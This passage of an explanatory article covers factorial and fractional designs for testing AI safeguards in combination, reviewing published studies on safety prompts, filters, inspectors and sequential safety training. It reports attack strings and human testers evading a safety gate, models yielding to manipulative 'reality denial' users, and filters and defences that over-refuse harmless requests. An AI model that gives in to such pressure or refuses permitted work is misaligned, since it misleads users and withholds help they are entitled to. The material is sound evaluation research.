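Confirmation is then on whenever one or three of the other safeguards are on. In the table, the cell names list the safeguards that are on, and the attack success rates are invented.

| Cell | A | B | C | D | B × C | A × D | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | − | − | − | − | + | + | 60 |
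| *ad* | + | − | − | + | + | + | 40 |
| *bd* | − | + | − | + | − | − | 20 |
| *cd* | − | − | + | + | − | − | 20 |
| *ab* | + | + | − | − | − | − | 20 |
| *ac* | + | − | + | − | − | − | 20 |
| *bc* | − | + | + | − | + | + | 30 |
| *abcd* | + | + | + | + | + | + | 10 |

Each safeguard is on in four cells and off in four, so its main effect is the difference between the averages of those two sets of cells. The prompt's main effect is 22.5 − 32.5 = −10 points.

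The columns for B × C and A × D are identical, which means that no calculation on these eight rates can separate the two interactions. They are aliased. To find every alias, multiply both sides of D = ABC by D. Any sign multiplied by itself is +1, so ABCD = +1 in all eight cells. Multiplying that equation by AB gives CD = AB, and the same step gives the other pairs:

- AB with CD
- AC with BD
- BC with AD
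- each main effect with the three-way interaction of the other safeguards, such as A with BCD

The rates in the table follow a rule in which the two filters are redundant. The rate starts at 60 per cent with no filter and at 30 per cent with either or both. The prompt and the confirmation step each lower it by 10 points. The true interaction between the filters is therefore +30 points, and the prompt and confirmation step do not interact.

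The evaluator estimates an interaction from the eight cells by subtracting the average rate in the "−" rows from the average in the "+" rows. This difference, called a contrast, is 35 − 20 = 15 here, and doubling it gives an interaction of +30. But the +30 is the sum of the BC and AD interactions, and the data would fit equally well if all of it came from the interaction between the prompt and confirmation.

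An evaluator who made that mistake would conclude that the prompt lowers the rate by 25 points without confirmation and raises it by 5 points with confirmation, and that each filter lowers it by 15 points in every setting. They might then drop the prompt from the full system, which would raise the rate from 10 to 20 per cent, and keep both filters, although removing either one would not change the rate.

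### Breaking an alias

One more cell, *acd*, can distinguish the two explanations. It removes the input filter from the full system. The rate will stay at 10 per cent if the filters are redundant, but rise to 25 per cent if the prompt and confirmation interact instead. This test assumes that no higher-order interaction affects the new cell. It also assumes that nothing else has changed since the first eight cells ran, so the evaluator should repeat a few of those at the same time.

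Running all eight missing cells completes the full design and removes every alias. If the system drifts between the two halves in a way that shifts all eight later cells equally, the drift is aliased only with the four-way interaction.

More replicates of the original eight cells would only estimate the sum of BC and AD more precisely.

### Resolution

Statisticians grade fractional designs by resolution, written as a Roman numeral. The resolution is the number of letters in the shortest product that stays constant across all cells. In the design above, that product is ABCD, so the resolution is IV.

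| Resolution | Aliases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III | Main effects with two-way interactions | Three safeguards in four cells, C = AB |
| IV | Two-way interactions with each other; main effects with three-way interactions | Four safeguards in eight cells, D = ABC |
| V | Two-way interactions with three-way interactions; main effects with four-way interactions | Five safeguards in 16 cells, E = ABCD |

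Resolution III is risky for safeguards that may overlap. A Resolution III test of the example's prompt and two redundant filters, without the confirmation step, could run only the four cells *a*, *b*, *c* and *abc*, which have rates of 50, 30, 30 and 20 per cent. The prompt's apparent main effect is the average of 50 and 20 minus the average of 30 and 30, or +5 points. The prompt actually lowers the rate by 10 points in every setting, but the contrast also includes +15 points from the redundancy between the filters.

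A comparison between "none" and "both" is a fractional design that uses two of the four cells of a 2×2. The prompt and module always have the same sign, so their main effects are aliased and the design has resolution II. The difference between the two cells is the sum of the main effects, which was −12.5 − 22.5 = −35 in the original worked example. The unused half contains the prompt-only and module-only cells, whose difference is one main effect minus the other, −12.5 + 22.5 = +10. With both halves, the evaluator can solve for each main effect.

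### Are high-order interactions small?

Users of fractional designs usually assume sparsity of effects, meaning that main effects and low-order interactions account for most of the variation in results. If the assumption is right, aliasing A with the BCD interaction only slightly distorts the estimate of A's effect.

For safeguards, it depends on how strong they are and how much they overlap. The table gives the contrasts for three safeguards and a baseline rate of 40 per cent, in percentage points. (A three-way contrast is a quarter of the three-way interaction.)

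| How the safeguards work | Main effect | Two-way contrast | Three-way contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently stops half of the attacks | −11.3 | +3.8 | −1.3 |
| Each independently stops nine in ten | −10.9 | +8.9 | −7.3 |
| Any one is enough to lower the rate to 10% | −7.5 | +7.5 | −7.5 |

Sparsity is a reasonable approximation for the weak safeguards, where effects of each order are a third the size of those one order lower. With strong safeguards, the first one lowers the rate so much that the others can lower it only slightly further, so the interactions are nearly as large as the main effects. Analysing the logarithm of the rate removes the interactions in both rows. It does not help with full redundancy, where only the cell with no safeguards differs from the rest, so every contrast is equally large on any scale.

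The eight-cell design is misleading for four redundant safeguards of this kind. Each safeguard's main effect is −3.75 points, but the estimate is −7.5 because it also includes the three-way interaction of the other safeguards, which adds another −3.75. If the evaluator had chosen the other eight cells, which leave out the unprotected system, every rate would be 10 per cent and all four safeguards would appear to have no effect.

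The assumption comes from experience with other kinds of system, so evaluators cannot rely on it for safeguards designed to back each other up. A good precaution is to test the unprotected system, the full stack, and any other combination of safeguards that the developer might deploy.

### An eight-cell test of a coding agent

In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the D = ABC design to test four additions to a coding agent that writes configuration files for scientific simulators. The additions were a search tool for the simulator's documentation, a stop check that prevents the agent from finishing with an invalid file, a validator the agent can call while working, and a short set of notes in its prompt. The researchers scored each file from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference.

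On 17 tasks for a geophysics simulator, with three runs per cell, the search tool lowered the score by 0.037. The other main effects were between −0.008 and +0.011. The reported spread between runs implies a standard error of about 0.009 for each effect, so only the search tool's effect is clearly different from zero.

The stop check and the validator run the same test on the file, so an evaluator would expect them to overlap. Their interaction is aliased with the interaction between the search tool and the notes. The estimated sum of the two is close to zero, which could mean that neither pair interacts or that the interactions cancel out. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the shared test makes the validator's effect harder to interpret. They also ran a ninth cell, with everything except the search tool, and describe it as the best combination predicted by the main effects. But according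 to the main effects they report, the best combination also leaves out the stop check, and that cell was already among the first eight.

The same design produced a much clearer result for a fluid-dynamics simulator. The stop check raised the average score by 0.168, while the other three main effects were within 0.01 of zero. All four cells with the stop check scored higher than all four without it. A fractional design works well when one component has an effect this large, but these results came from a single run of 30 tasks.

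### Sixteen configurations with two seeds each

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a fractional design, which made sense because each cell required training a separate small language model. The study tested five changes: an attention gate, a different optimiser, extra normalisation, a mixture-of-experts design and a hybrid form of attention. It covered 16 of the 32 combinations in a resolution V design and trained each one twice, with different random seeds.

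Four of the changes lowered the model's prediction error on average, and the gate made almost no difference. Six of the ten two-way contrasts were larger than the study's margin for noise, and the interaction contrasts from the two seeds had a correlation of 0.94. But each two-way contrast could still include a three-way interaction. As Sengupta notes, repeated runs measure random variation but do not remove aliases.

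All 16 combinations have an odd number of changes switched on, so they leave out the model with no changes. Sengupta trained that baseline separately and found that adding only the gate reduced its error by 0.019, although the gate had no average benefit across the 16 combinations. The design also has no combination of four changes, so it does not directly test whether removing the gate from the full model would help.

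In any half-fraction that fixes the product of all the factors, including the eight-cell design above, no two cells differ by only one safeguard, so the design does not measure any simple effect directly. To estimate the effect of removing one safeguard from the full stack, a developer needs an extra cell or a model that assumes the higher-order interactions are negligible.

Sengupta's results also show why one run per cell is difficult to analyse. With one seed, estimating the overall average, five main effects and ten interactions uses all 16 results, leaving none to measure noise. A common solution, Lenth's method, estimates the noise from the spread of the estimated effects, assuming that most true effects are zero. Many of the effects here were real, so the method put the noise at about six times the level measured from repeated runs. With that estimate, the effects of only three changes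 could be distinguished from zero, while the repeated runs also revealed the benefit of normalisation and several interactions.

In most safeguard evaluations, researchers can estimate noise from the variation between test cases. They need a method like Lenth's only when each cell produces a single number, such as the result of one training run or one campaign by an adaptive attacker.

### A computer-chosen subset

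Multiplying signs works neatly when every factor has two levels. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tested systems that find relevant documents and write answers from them. There were eight factors with two to five levels each, or 30,720 combinations. The paper used a D-optimal design, in which software searches for the set of runs that estimates a chosen model most precisely.

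The plan had 242 runs, enough to estimate all 28 two-way interactions. Because many factors had more than two levels, the statistical model had 232 parameters: one overall average, 22 for main effects and 209 for interactions. But only 167 runs finished, too few to estimate all the interactions. Another 12 exceeded the time limit, and Levy and colleagues dropped 63 after a separate test found that one option had no measurable effect on retrieval and roughly doubled the response time. They based that decision on testing a component in isolation, the practice their study was meant to question.

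They instead compared the performance of combined systems with the sum of the gains measured separately. Three techniques whose separate gains summed to 46.6 per cent improved retrieval by 17.2 per cent in a system that combined them. Across 17 combinations, the median shortfall was 41 per cent. This is good evidence that the gains are not additive, but it does not show which techniques interact.

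### Screening before a confirmatory trial

Fractional designs are most useful for screening, which aims to find a few promising candidates for a later, more rigorous test. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* (Wright-Hughes, Willis and colleagues, 2022) describes one such experiment, ENACT. It tested six changes to the reports that tell British health workers how their care compares with a standard. The changes included adding a graph, links to optional detail and a quotation from a patient.

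Wright-Hughes and colleagues used 32 of the 64 combinations to limit the work of building and checking every version for five different audits. The design had resolution VI, so two-way interactions were aliased only with four-way and higher ones. Participants read a report online and rated how strongly they intended to meet the standard, from −3 to +3. The researchers analysed 638 of the 1,241 randomised entries and excluded the other 603 because those came from a five-day period in which someone had repeatedly completed the survey to collect £25 vouchers.

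None of the six changes had a significant main effect on intention, but the graph and the optional detail interacted (about −0.45 points, *p* = 0.047). Intention was lower when a report had both or neither than when it had only one. A developer who screened by main effects alone would have rejected all six changes and missed this interaction.

This result is tentative, however. With 15 two-way interactions, chance alone would produce, on average, about three *p*-values below 0.05 in every four experiments. The model's predictions for clinical staff ranged from 1.22 for the worst combination to 2.40 for the best, but Wright-Hughes and colleagues used the same data to choose the model and identify the best combination, so the gap is probably exaggerated. They did not correct for multiple tests because they expected later experiments to rule out false positives. The next stage in the framework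 they followed is a definitive randomised trial of the chosen package.

Safeguard evaluators can likewise use a fractional design on existing attacks to narrow the choice to two or three configurations. They then compare those with the current system on new attacks, having chosen the main comparison in advance.

### When some cells cannot exist

Sometimes the evaluator cannot build every cell in the plan. A vendor may not let customers disable its filter, a monitor may need the output of another safeguard, or two classifiers together may exceed the time limit. Replacing a missing cell with the nearest available one changes which effects are aliased, often without anyone noticing.

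In another experiment, Ho and colleagues tested six cells with each of two models on a molecular-dynamics simulator. In their summary for the DeepSeek model, they credited the notes in the prompt with the largest effect, +2.13 on a ten-point scale. But every cell with the notes also had the search tool, the stop check or both, and the only cell without the notes had no additions at all. The 2.13 points are the difference between the average score of the five assisted versions and the unaided agent's score of 4.56, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the notes.

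If a safeguard is always on, the evaluator can leave it on in every cell and state that the results apply only to systems that have it. If safeguard B depends on safeguard A, the evaluator can combine them into a single factor with three levels: neither, A alone, and both. For more complicated restrictions, software can choose a D-optimal set from the possible cells. In each case, the evaluator should list the aliases again before running anything.

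### Main effects and Shapley values

Developers sometimes want to divide the total improvement from a bundle of safeguards among its parts. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this by averaging each safeguard's contribution over every possible order of adding the safeguards. With two safeguards there are two orders, and the Shapley values equal the main effects.

With three safeguards there are six orders, and the two measures give different weights to a safeguard's four simple effects.

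| Other safeguards already on | Weight in the main effect | Weight in the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Only one of them | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Only the other one | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/3 |

With three safeguards, each one's Shapley value equals its main effect plus one twelfth of the three-way interaction, so the two differ only when there is a three-way interaction. Shapley values always sum to the bundle's effect, but main effects may not when there are three or more safeguards. Suppose any one of three safeguards lowers the attack success rate from 40 to 10 per cent, and adding the others has no further effect. Each main effect is −7.5 points, so the three sum to −22.5, short of the full 30-point fall. Each Shapley value is −10 points, so the three sum to −30.

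Shapley values are convenient for assigning credit, but they require a rate for every cell or a model that fills in the missing ones. They are also less precise than main effects because they put more weight on a few cells. With five safeguards and equal variance in every cell, a Shapley value's standard error is about 30 per cent larger.

A developer cannot tell from Shapley values, or from main effects, whether it is safe to remove a safeguard. Each Shapley value would also be −10 if all three safeguards were necessary.

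## What experiments that cross safeguards have found

Some published experiments test enough combinations of safeguards to compare them alone and together. Even with a score for every combination, it can be hard to tell whether an interaction comes from the safeguards or from a small sample, a flawed judge or a single training run.

### A safety prompt and an inspector

Hua, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *TrustAgent*, tested a safety prompt and a mitigation module on agents that plan actions with software tools. At each planning step, the system retrieves the five most relevant rules from a collection of safety regulations and adds them to the prompt. The module is a second language model, called the inspector, that checks each proposed action against the retrieved rules, explains any violation and asks the agent to revise the action. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, the run stops.

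The models are now several generations old, but the paper reports all four cells for one group of tasks, those involving medicines. A typical task is to give a friend a painkiller, which is safe only if the agent first checks the friend's allergies, possible interactions with other drugs and the expiry date. The safety score runs from 0 (a severe risk is likely) to 3 (certainly no risk). Higher scores are better here, so a negative interaction between the safeguards means they overlap.

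| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Inspector only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.65 | 2.94 | 2.40 | 2.85 | +0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 2.04 | 2.15 | −0.88 |
| Claude-2 | 1.33 | 2.56 | 2.43 | 2.72 | −0.94 |
| Claude-instant | 1.73 | 2.46 | 2.60 | 2.44 | −0.89 |
| Mixtral | 0.85 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 2.83 | −0.38 |

Overlap is plausible because both safeguards draw on the same regulations. Some of the measured overlap comes from the scale's maximum of 3. Claude-2's separate gains of 1.23 and 1.10 would raise its score from 1.33 to 3.66, so its interaction had to be −0.66 or lower. GPT-3.5's separate gains would raise its score only to 3.03, so the maximum explains almost none of its −0.88 interaction.

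Hua and colleagues give no error bars. They ran 70 tasks across five subject areas twice each, and the rounded averages for GPT-4 on the medicine tasks suggest about 20 scored runs per cell. If scores within a cell had a standard deviation of 1 point, 20 independent runs per cell would give the interaction an interval of about ±0.9. The three largest interactions are right at that limit. The true intervals are probably wider, because two runs of the same task at temperature zero are nearly identical. The data therefore suggest overlap in the weaker models but don't establish it for any one of them.

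Adding the second safeguard also made little difference to helpfulness, which the study scored from 0 to 3. Averaged over the five models, helpfulness was 0.71 with neither safeguard, 1.12 with the prompt, 1.19 with the inspector and 1.15 with both. All these scores call for caution, partly because GPT-4 simulated the tools, acted as the inspector and graded the results. Using the same model as inspector and grader gives the inspector an advantage over the prompt.

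### Four prompt snippets and a filter

In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) crossed four optional system prompt snippets with three filter settings, for 48 combinations. Two snippets tell the model to resist jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around its safety rules, and two forbid it to write malware. The filter is a classifier that replaces a reply with a standard refusal when the estimated probability of harm reaches a threshold. Abdulkadir tested Mistral-7B-Instruct under each combination on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests. Abdulkadir wanted to show that an automatic search could find good configurations faster than testing every combination. Readers can also use the full test's results, which the paper prints for 47 combinations, to estimate effects that it does not report.

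The paper illustrates the value of filtering with a single comparison, in which the "strict" filter lowered the malware success rate from 48 to 38 per cent when no snippets were used. Over the 15 snippet combinations with published figures, however, the average fall was only 2.7 points, so much of the 10-point fall was probably chance. Despite their names, the "mild" filter blocks more than the strict one, because it blocks a reply at a probability of 0.5 rather than 0.8. It lowered the rate by 6.4 points on average.

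The table gives each snippet's average effect on that rate, in percentage points, over the eight settings of the other snippets.

| Snippet | Effect with no filter | Effect with the mild filter | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak snippet | +5.3 | −0.5 | −5.8 |
| Second jailbreak snippet | −3.8 | −3.5 | +0.3 |
| First malware snippet | +1.8 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Second malware snippet | +1.3 | 0.0 | −1.3 |

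If all the runs were independent, each interaction in the grid would have an interval of about ±10 points, so none of them is clearly different from zero. The results also show no sign that the two snippets against malware reduced it.

A larger sample would not have fixed the measurement, because the same classifier both filters the replies and judges them. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the filter and the metrics share blind spots, but the judge may also be counting refusals as successes. The mild filter turns every reply that scores 0.5 or more into a refusal. If the judge uses the same threshold, the 43.5 per cent of malware requests that still count as successes must be refusals that the classifier rated harmful, which is possible because it reads the user's request together with the reply. The jailbreak results fit this explanation. With the mild filter on, the success rate was exactly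 90 per cent in 14 of the 16 cells and 88 per cent in the other two, so the snippets seem to have made little difference.

The results for harmless requests have a related flaw. The classifier flagged 39 per cent of the replies as harmful without a filter and 23 per cent with the mild filter. The paper treats the lower figure as better behaviour on harmless requests. If the two thresholds match, the filter lowered the figure by refusing about 39 per cent of harmless requests. An evaluator needs to count those refusals directly, using a judge that is not part of the filter.

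### A truthful system prompt under pressure

A safeguard's effect can also depend on how users behave. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, gave six models a system prompt that put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. They crossed this with four manipulative styles in the user's message, each present or absent, for 32 cells. The styles were demands for obedience, insults, approval that depends on compliance, and "reality denial", which tells the model to accept the user's version of the facts. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests with about 30,000 items in total. In one part of the study, the user suggested a wrong answer and a judge model recorded whether the tested model accepted it.

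The paper reports coefficients from a logistic regression with −1/+1 coding and standard errors clustered by question. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coefficient on the system prompt is 0.587 and the coefficient on its interaction with reality denial is −0.537. Moving from the accuracy prompt to the satisfaction prompt therefore raises the log-odds of giving in by 2 × (0.587 + 0.537) = 2.25 when the user does not deny reality, which multiplies the odds by 9.5. When the user does deny reality, the log-odds rise by 2 × (0.587 − 0.537) = 0.10, which multiplies the odds by 1.1. The same calculation for every model gives the factor by which the accuracy prompt lowers the odds of giving in, compared with the satisfaction prompt.

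| Model | Without reality denial | With reality denial | Interaction significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 16.3 | 5.7 | No |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.7 | 5.4 | No |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.2 | 7.2 | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 3.9 | No |

On Gemini and Qwen3-Max, the accuracy prompt lost its advantage with the kind of user that made it most necessary. The system prompt had no statistically significant main effect on Qwen3-Max, so an evaluator looking only at main effects would have missed a sixfold difference.

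Every cell in the design uses either the accuracy prompt or the satisfaction prompt, so the results cannot show how much of the difference comes from the accuracy prompt helping and how much from the satisfaction prompt doing harm. The odds ratios also do not give the underlying rates, since an odds ratio of 9.5 could mean a fall from 50 to 9.5 per cent or from 1 to 0.1 per cent.

GPT-5's standard error is also puzzlingly large. Its coefficient on the system prompt is 1.13 but is significant only at the 1 per cent level, which implies a standard error of at least 0.34. With 30,000 questions in each of 32 cells, it would normally be far smaller. GPT-5 may have answered only a small sample of the questions, or almost never given in under some conditions.

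### Training defences in sequence

A prompt and a filter can run at the same time, but developers usually train a model for one purpose before training it for another. The second round of training alters a model that the first has already changed, so combining two training-based safeguards gives two different systems, depending on the order. A full design therefore has five cells: neither safeguard, each one alone, and both in each order.

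Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested pairs of safeguards applied one after the other. They used six training methods, two each for safety, privacy and fairness risks, on six open-weight models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Pairing each method with those aimed at a different risk, in both orders, gave 144 sequences across the six models. They measured safety risk as the attack success rate on 404 harmful prompts. Privacy risk was the model's ability to complete facts about fictitious authors that the researchers had taught it and then tried to make it forget. Fairness risk was the strength of its preference for stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences, where zero means no preference.

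In 57 of the 144 sequences (40 per cent), the second method reduced the risk it targeted, but the risk targeted by the first method rose again. Meng and colleagues call this a defence conflict. It occurred in 30 of the 48 sequences that began with fairness training, 18 of the 48 that began with safety and 9 of the 48 that began with privacy.

The 57 conflicts vary widely in size. In 19, the second method reversed less than 5 per cent of the first method's gain, which could easily be noise. In ten, it reversed more than half. In another 81 sequences, the second method lowered the first risk further.

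The clearest pattern involves continuous adversarial training (CAT), which trains a model to stay safe despite small disturbances to its internal representation of the input. Unbias, the other method in the table, makes a model unlearn stereotyped associations. The table shows fairness risk from 0 to 100, with interactions calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Model | Neither | CAT only | Unbias only | CAT, then Unbias | Unbias, then CAT | Interaction, CAT first | Interaction, Unbias first |
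|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 31.2 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 23.2 | −5.4 | +14.2 |
| Llama, 8B | 34.2 | 36.4 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 27.3 | −1.8 | +15.8 |
| Gemma, 2B | 16.5 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 11.0 | +3.7 | +10.1 |
| Gemma, 7B | 18.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 9.0 | +3.4 | +7.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 26.0 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 17.2 | +3.3 | +17.1 |
| Qwen, 7B | 29.4 | 32.4 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 17.0 | +0.3 | +10.7 |

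CAT alone changed fairness risk by less than 4 points in every model. When applied after Unbias, it raised that risk by 4 to 18 points, reversing 30 to 72 per cent of the improvement from Unbias. When CAT came first, the effects of the two methods were close to additive. Applying CAT first is therefore better for a team that wants both, at least for models like these. That order gave lower fairness risk in all six models and a lower attack success rate in four. Of the other two, one had an attack success rate of 16 per cent instead of 13, and the other had a rate of 0.7 per cent in either order.

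Each sequence comes from a single training run, so Meng and colleagues warn against treating any one conflict as a stable property of the methods, or the 40 per cent as an estimate of how often conflicts happen. The finding about CAT is more convincing than most because CAT also partly reversed the other fairness method in all six models, so the direction was the same in all 12 sequences. Sequences on the same model share a starting point, so these are not 12 independent tests, but random variation between training runs would rarely produce such agreement.

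A conflict in this sense compares the model only before and after the second method, whereas an interaction also takes into account the cell in which that method runs alone. On the 2B Gemma model, safety training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies, lowered the attack success rate from 57 to 41 per cent. Applying the privacy method NPO after DPO raised the rate by 11 points, to 52 per cent. NPO alone raised it by 24 points, from 57 to 81 per cent. NPO makes this model less safe with or without DPO, so the rise after DPO does not show that NPO undid the safety training. The interaction of −13 points means that the safety training reduced the increase in attack success caused by NPO.

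Meng and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. For 11 selected sequences, they identified directions in the models' internal activations that correspond to a risk, and measured how far each round of training moved the model along them. The second method moved the model in the opposite direction from the first in all eight sequences where protection weakened, and in none of the other three. But the size of this opposing movement poorly predicted how much protection was lost. The sequence that lost 70 per cent of its protection had one of the weakest opposing movements.

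Adding a penalty for such opposing movements to the second round of training removed the measured loss of the first protection in six conflicting sequences, while keeping at least 97 per cent of the second method's gain. If the result holds in repeated training runs, developers could use the penalty when they cannot choose the order of the two methods, for instance when a request to delete data arrives after safety training.

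### Several outcomes in every cell

CAT alone cut the attack success rate of the 7B Qwen model from 68 to 0.6 per cent. A model could reach that rate by refusing nearly every request, and *Defenses at Odds* does not measure over-refusal. It reports that scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test mostly stayed within a few points of the baseline, but such a test may not show whether a model refuses ordinary requests.

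An earlier paper from the same group, *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), measured more outcomes. It compared 32 defended models with their undefended versions on nine outcomes, including over-refusal. The group trained 18 of the defended models and used 14 released by other researchers. Each comparison tests one defence, so the study does not cross safeguards, but it shows that a crossed experiment with a single outcome would miss changes in other risks. Of 166 comparisons on risks that the defence did not target, 128 (77 per cent) showed a statistically significant change, with the risk rising in 83 and falling in 45.

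The tests used five runs of each model on the same prompts, so a significant result means only that a change exceeded the random variation between runs on those prompts. Still, chance would produce only about eight significant results in 166.

The over-refusal results show why evaluators should read over-refusal alongside the misuse score, which is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. The table covers the 12 models the researchers trained for fairness or privacy. Each entry gives the percentage change in misuse, then in over-refusal.

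| Defence | Llama, 1B | Llama, 8B | Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbias (fairness) | −6.0, +7.1 | −3.6, +4.6 | +10.0, −4.0 |
| Task vector (fairness) | −2.9, +13.6 | +7.2, −6.5 | +56.3, −12.8 |
| NPO (privacy) | +35.2, −5.8 | −12.4, +7.8 | −15.5, +9.2 |
| RMU (privacy) | −8.4, +8.1 | +0.5, −3.2 | +1.0, −4.4 |

Misuse and refusals of harmless requests moved in opposite directions in all 12 models, as happens when training makes a model more or less willing to refuse requests in general. An evaluator who recorded only misuse would have seen it fall under six of the defences but missed the rise in refusals of harmless requests.

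By contrast, misuse and over-refusal both rose in eight of the nine released models with fairness or privacy defences, and both fell in the other. The eight had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Misuse rose by similar amounts in the 1B Llama model with NPO (35 per cent) and a released 7B model with a fairness defence called DAMA (32 per cent), but over-refusal fell by 6 per cent in the first and rose by 20 per cent in the second.

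The 166 comparisons leave out the effect of safety training on over-refusal, even though safety training is the defence most likely to cause it. This is because the authors class over-refusal as a safety outcome and compare only across categories.

How evaluators test for a risk can matter as much as which risks they test for. One Mistral model trained to unlearn harmful behaviour responded to direct requests for private information exactly as the original model did, but when researchers tried to extract e-mail addresses from its training data, leakage was 60 per cent higher than in the original.

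Meng and colleagues also included a control for the effect of further training itself. In four cases where a defence had raised another risk, they trained the original model on mathematics problems for a similar amount of training. The risk fell in two cases and rose in the other two, though by less than with the defence. In the Gemma model, the task-vector method raised misuse by 56 per cent and the mathematics training raised it by 20 per cent, so over a third of that side effect might come from further training of any kind.

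In a 2×2 design, the interaction can have different signs for different outcomes. In the 1B Llama model that received CAT and then Unbias, the interaction was −5 points for fairness risk, where the two methods reinforced each other, and +6 points for the attack success rate, where they overlapped.

### A preprint on safety gates

*Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI* is a preprint on Zenodo, where researchers deposit their own work without peer review. The experiment crossed four types of safety gate, one of them a sham, with two sources of temptation and two states of a ledger, over 11,700 trials. The temptation and ledger factors appear to describe the test situation, so the design measures how one safeguard performs in different settings and does not compare several safeguards.

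The preprint calls the gate the dominant factor because its partial eta squared was 0.924. This statistic is the variation that a factor accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It ranges from 0 to 1, so 0.924 is very high. But it depends heavily on which conditions the experimenter chose, and can change with them even if the gate always stops 98 per cent of violations.

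| Violations without the gate, % | Violations with the gate, % | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The gate is equally good in every row, but the statistic falls because a less tempting test leaves fewer violations to prevent and more random variation between trials. The choice of gates also affects the statistic, as the choice of benchmarks did in Gringras's study of scaffolds.

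The preprint's own tests against attackers support the same point. Machine-optimised attack strings evaded the gate 94 per cent of the time, human testers 51 per cent and an adaptive language model 46 per cent. If every attack succeeded without the gate and 94 per cent succeeded with it, partial eta squared would be about 0.03. The preprint presents the measurement method as its contribution and does not claim that the gate is robust. The abstract also reports two independent replications, which is more than most work in this area has. A developer would find the violation rate in each cell more useful than the figure of 0.924.

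### Gaps in the evidence

The four experiments that publish crossed results differ in what a reader can recover from them.

| Study | Results published | Over-refusal | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | All four cells, medicine tasks only | Helpfulness score instead | None given |
| Abdulkadir | 47 of 48 cells | Not counted directly | None given |
| An and colleagues | Regression coefficients | Not measured | Significance levels, clustered by question |
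| *Defenses at Odds* | All five cells for each pair | Not measured | One training run per sequence |

The most consistent result is that interactions depend on the model. When used alone, the inspector helped four of the five agents but not GPT-4, and reality denial disabled the accuracy prompt on two of the six models. A developer who switches models therefore has reason to rerun the cells, even if the safeguards stay the same.

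All four experiments used fixed test cases, so none shows how a combination of safeguards holds up when an attacker adapts to it. Deep and colleagues did use an adaptive attacker, but left most configurations untested. Neither of the prompt-and-module experiments included repeated runs, which led Zhu and Chang to doubt the interaction they had found in the hotel marketplace. Each also tested only one way of switching its module off, although the method used to do this greatly changed the results for BARBICAN.

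These papers also report averages or coefficients, but not the outcome of each test case under each combination of safeguards. Claude-instant scored 2.60 with the inspector alone and 2.44 with both the inspector and the prompt, but without the individual outcomes, readers cannot tell whether the prompt interfered with the inspector.
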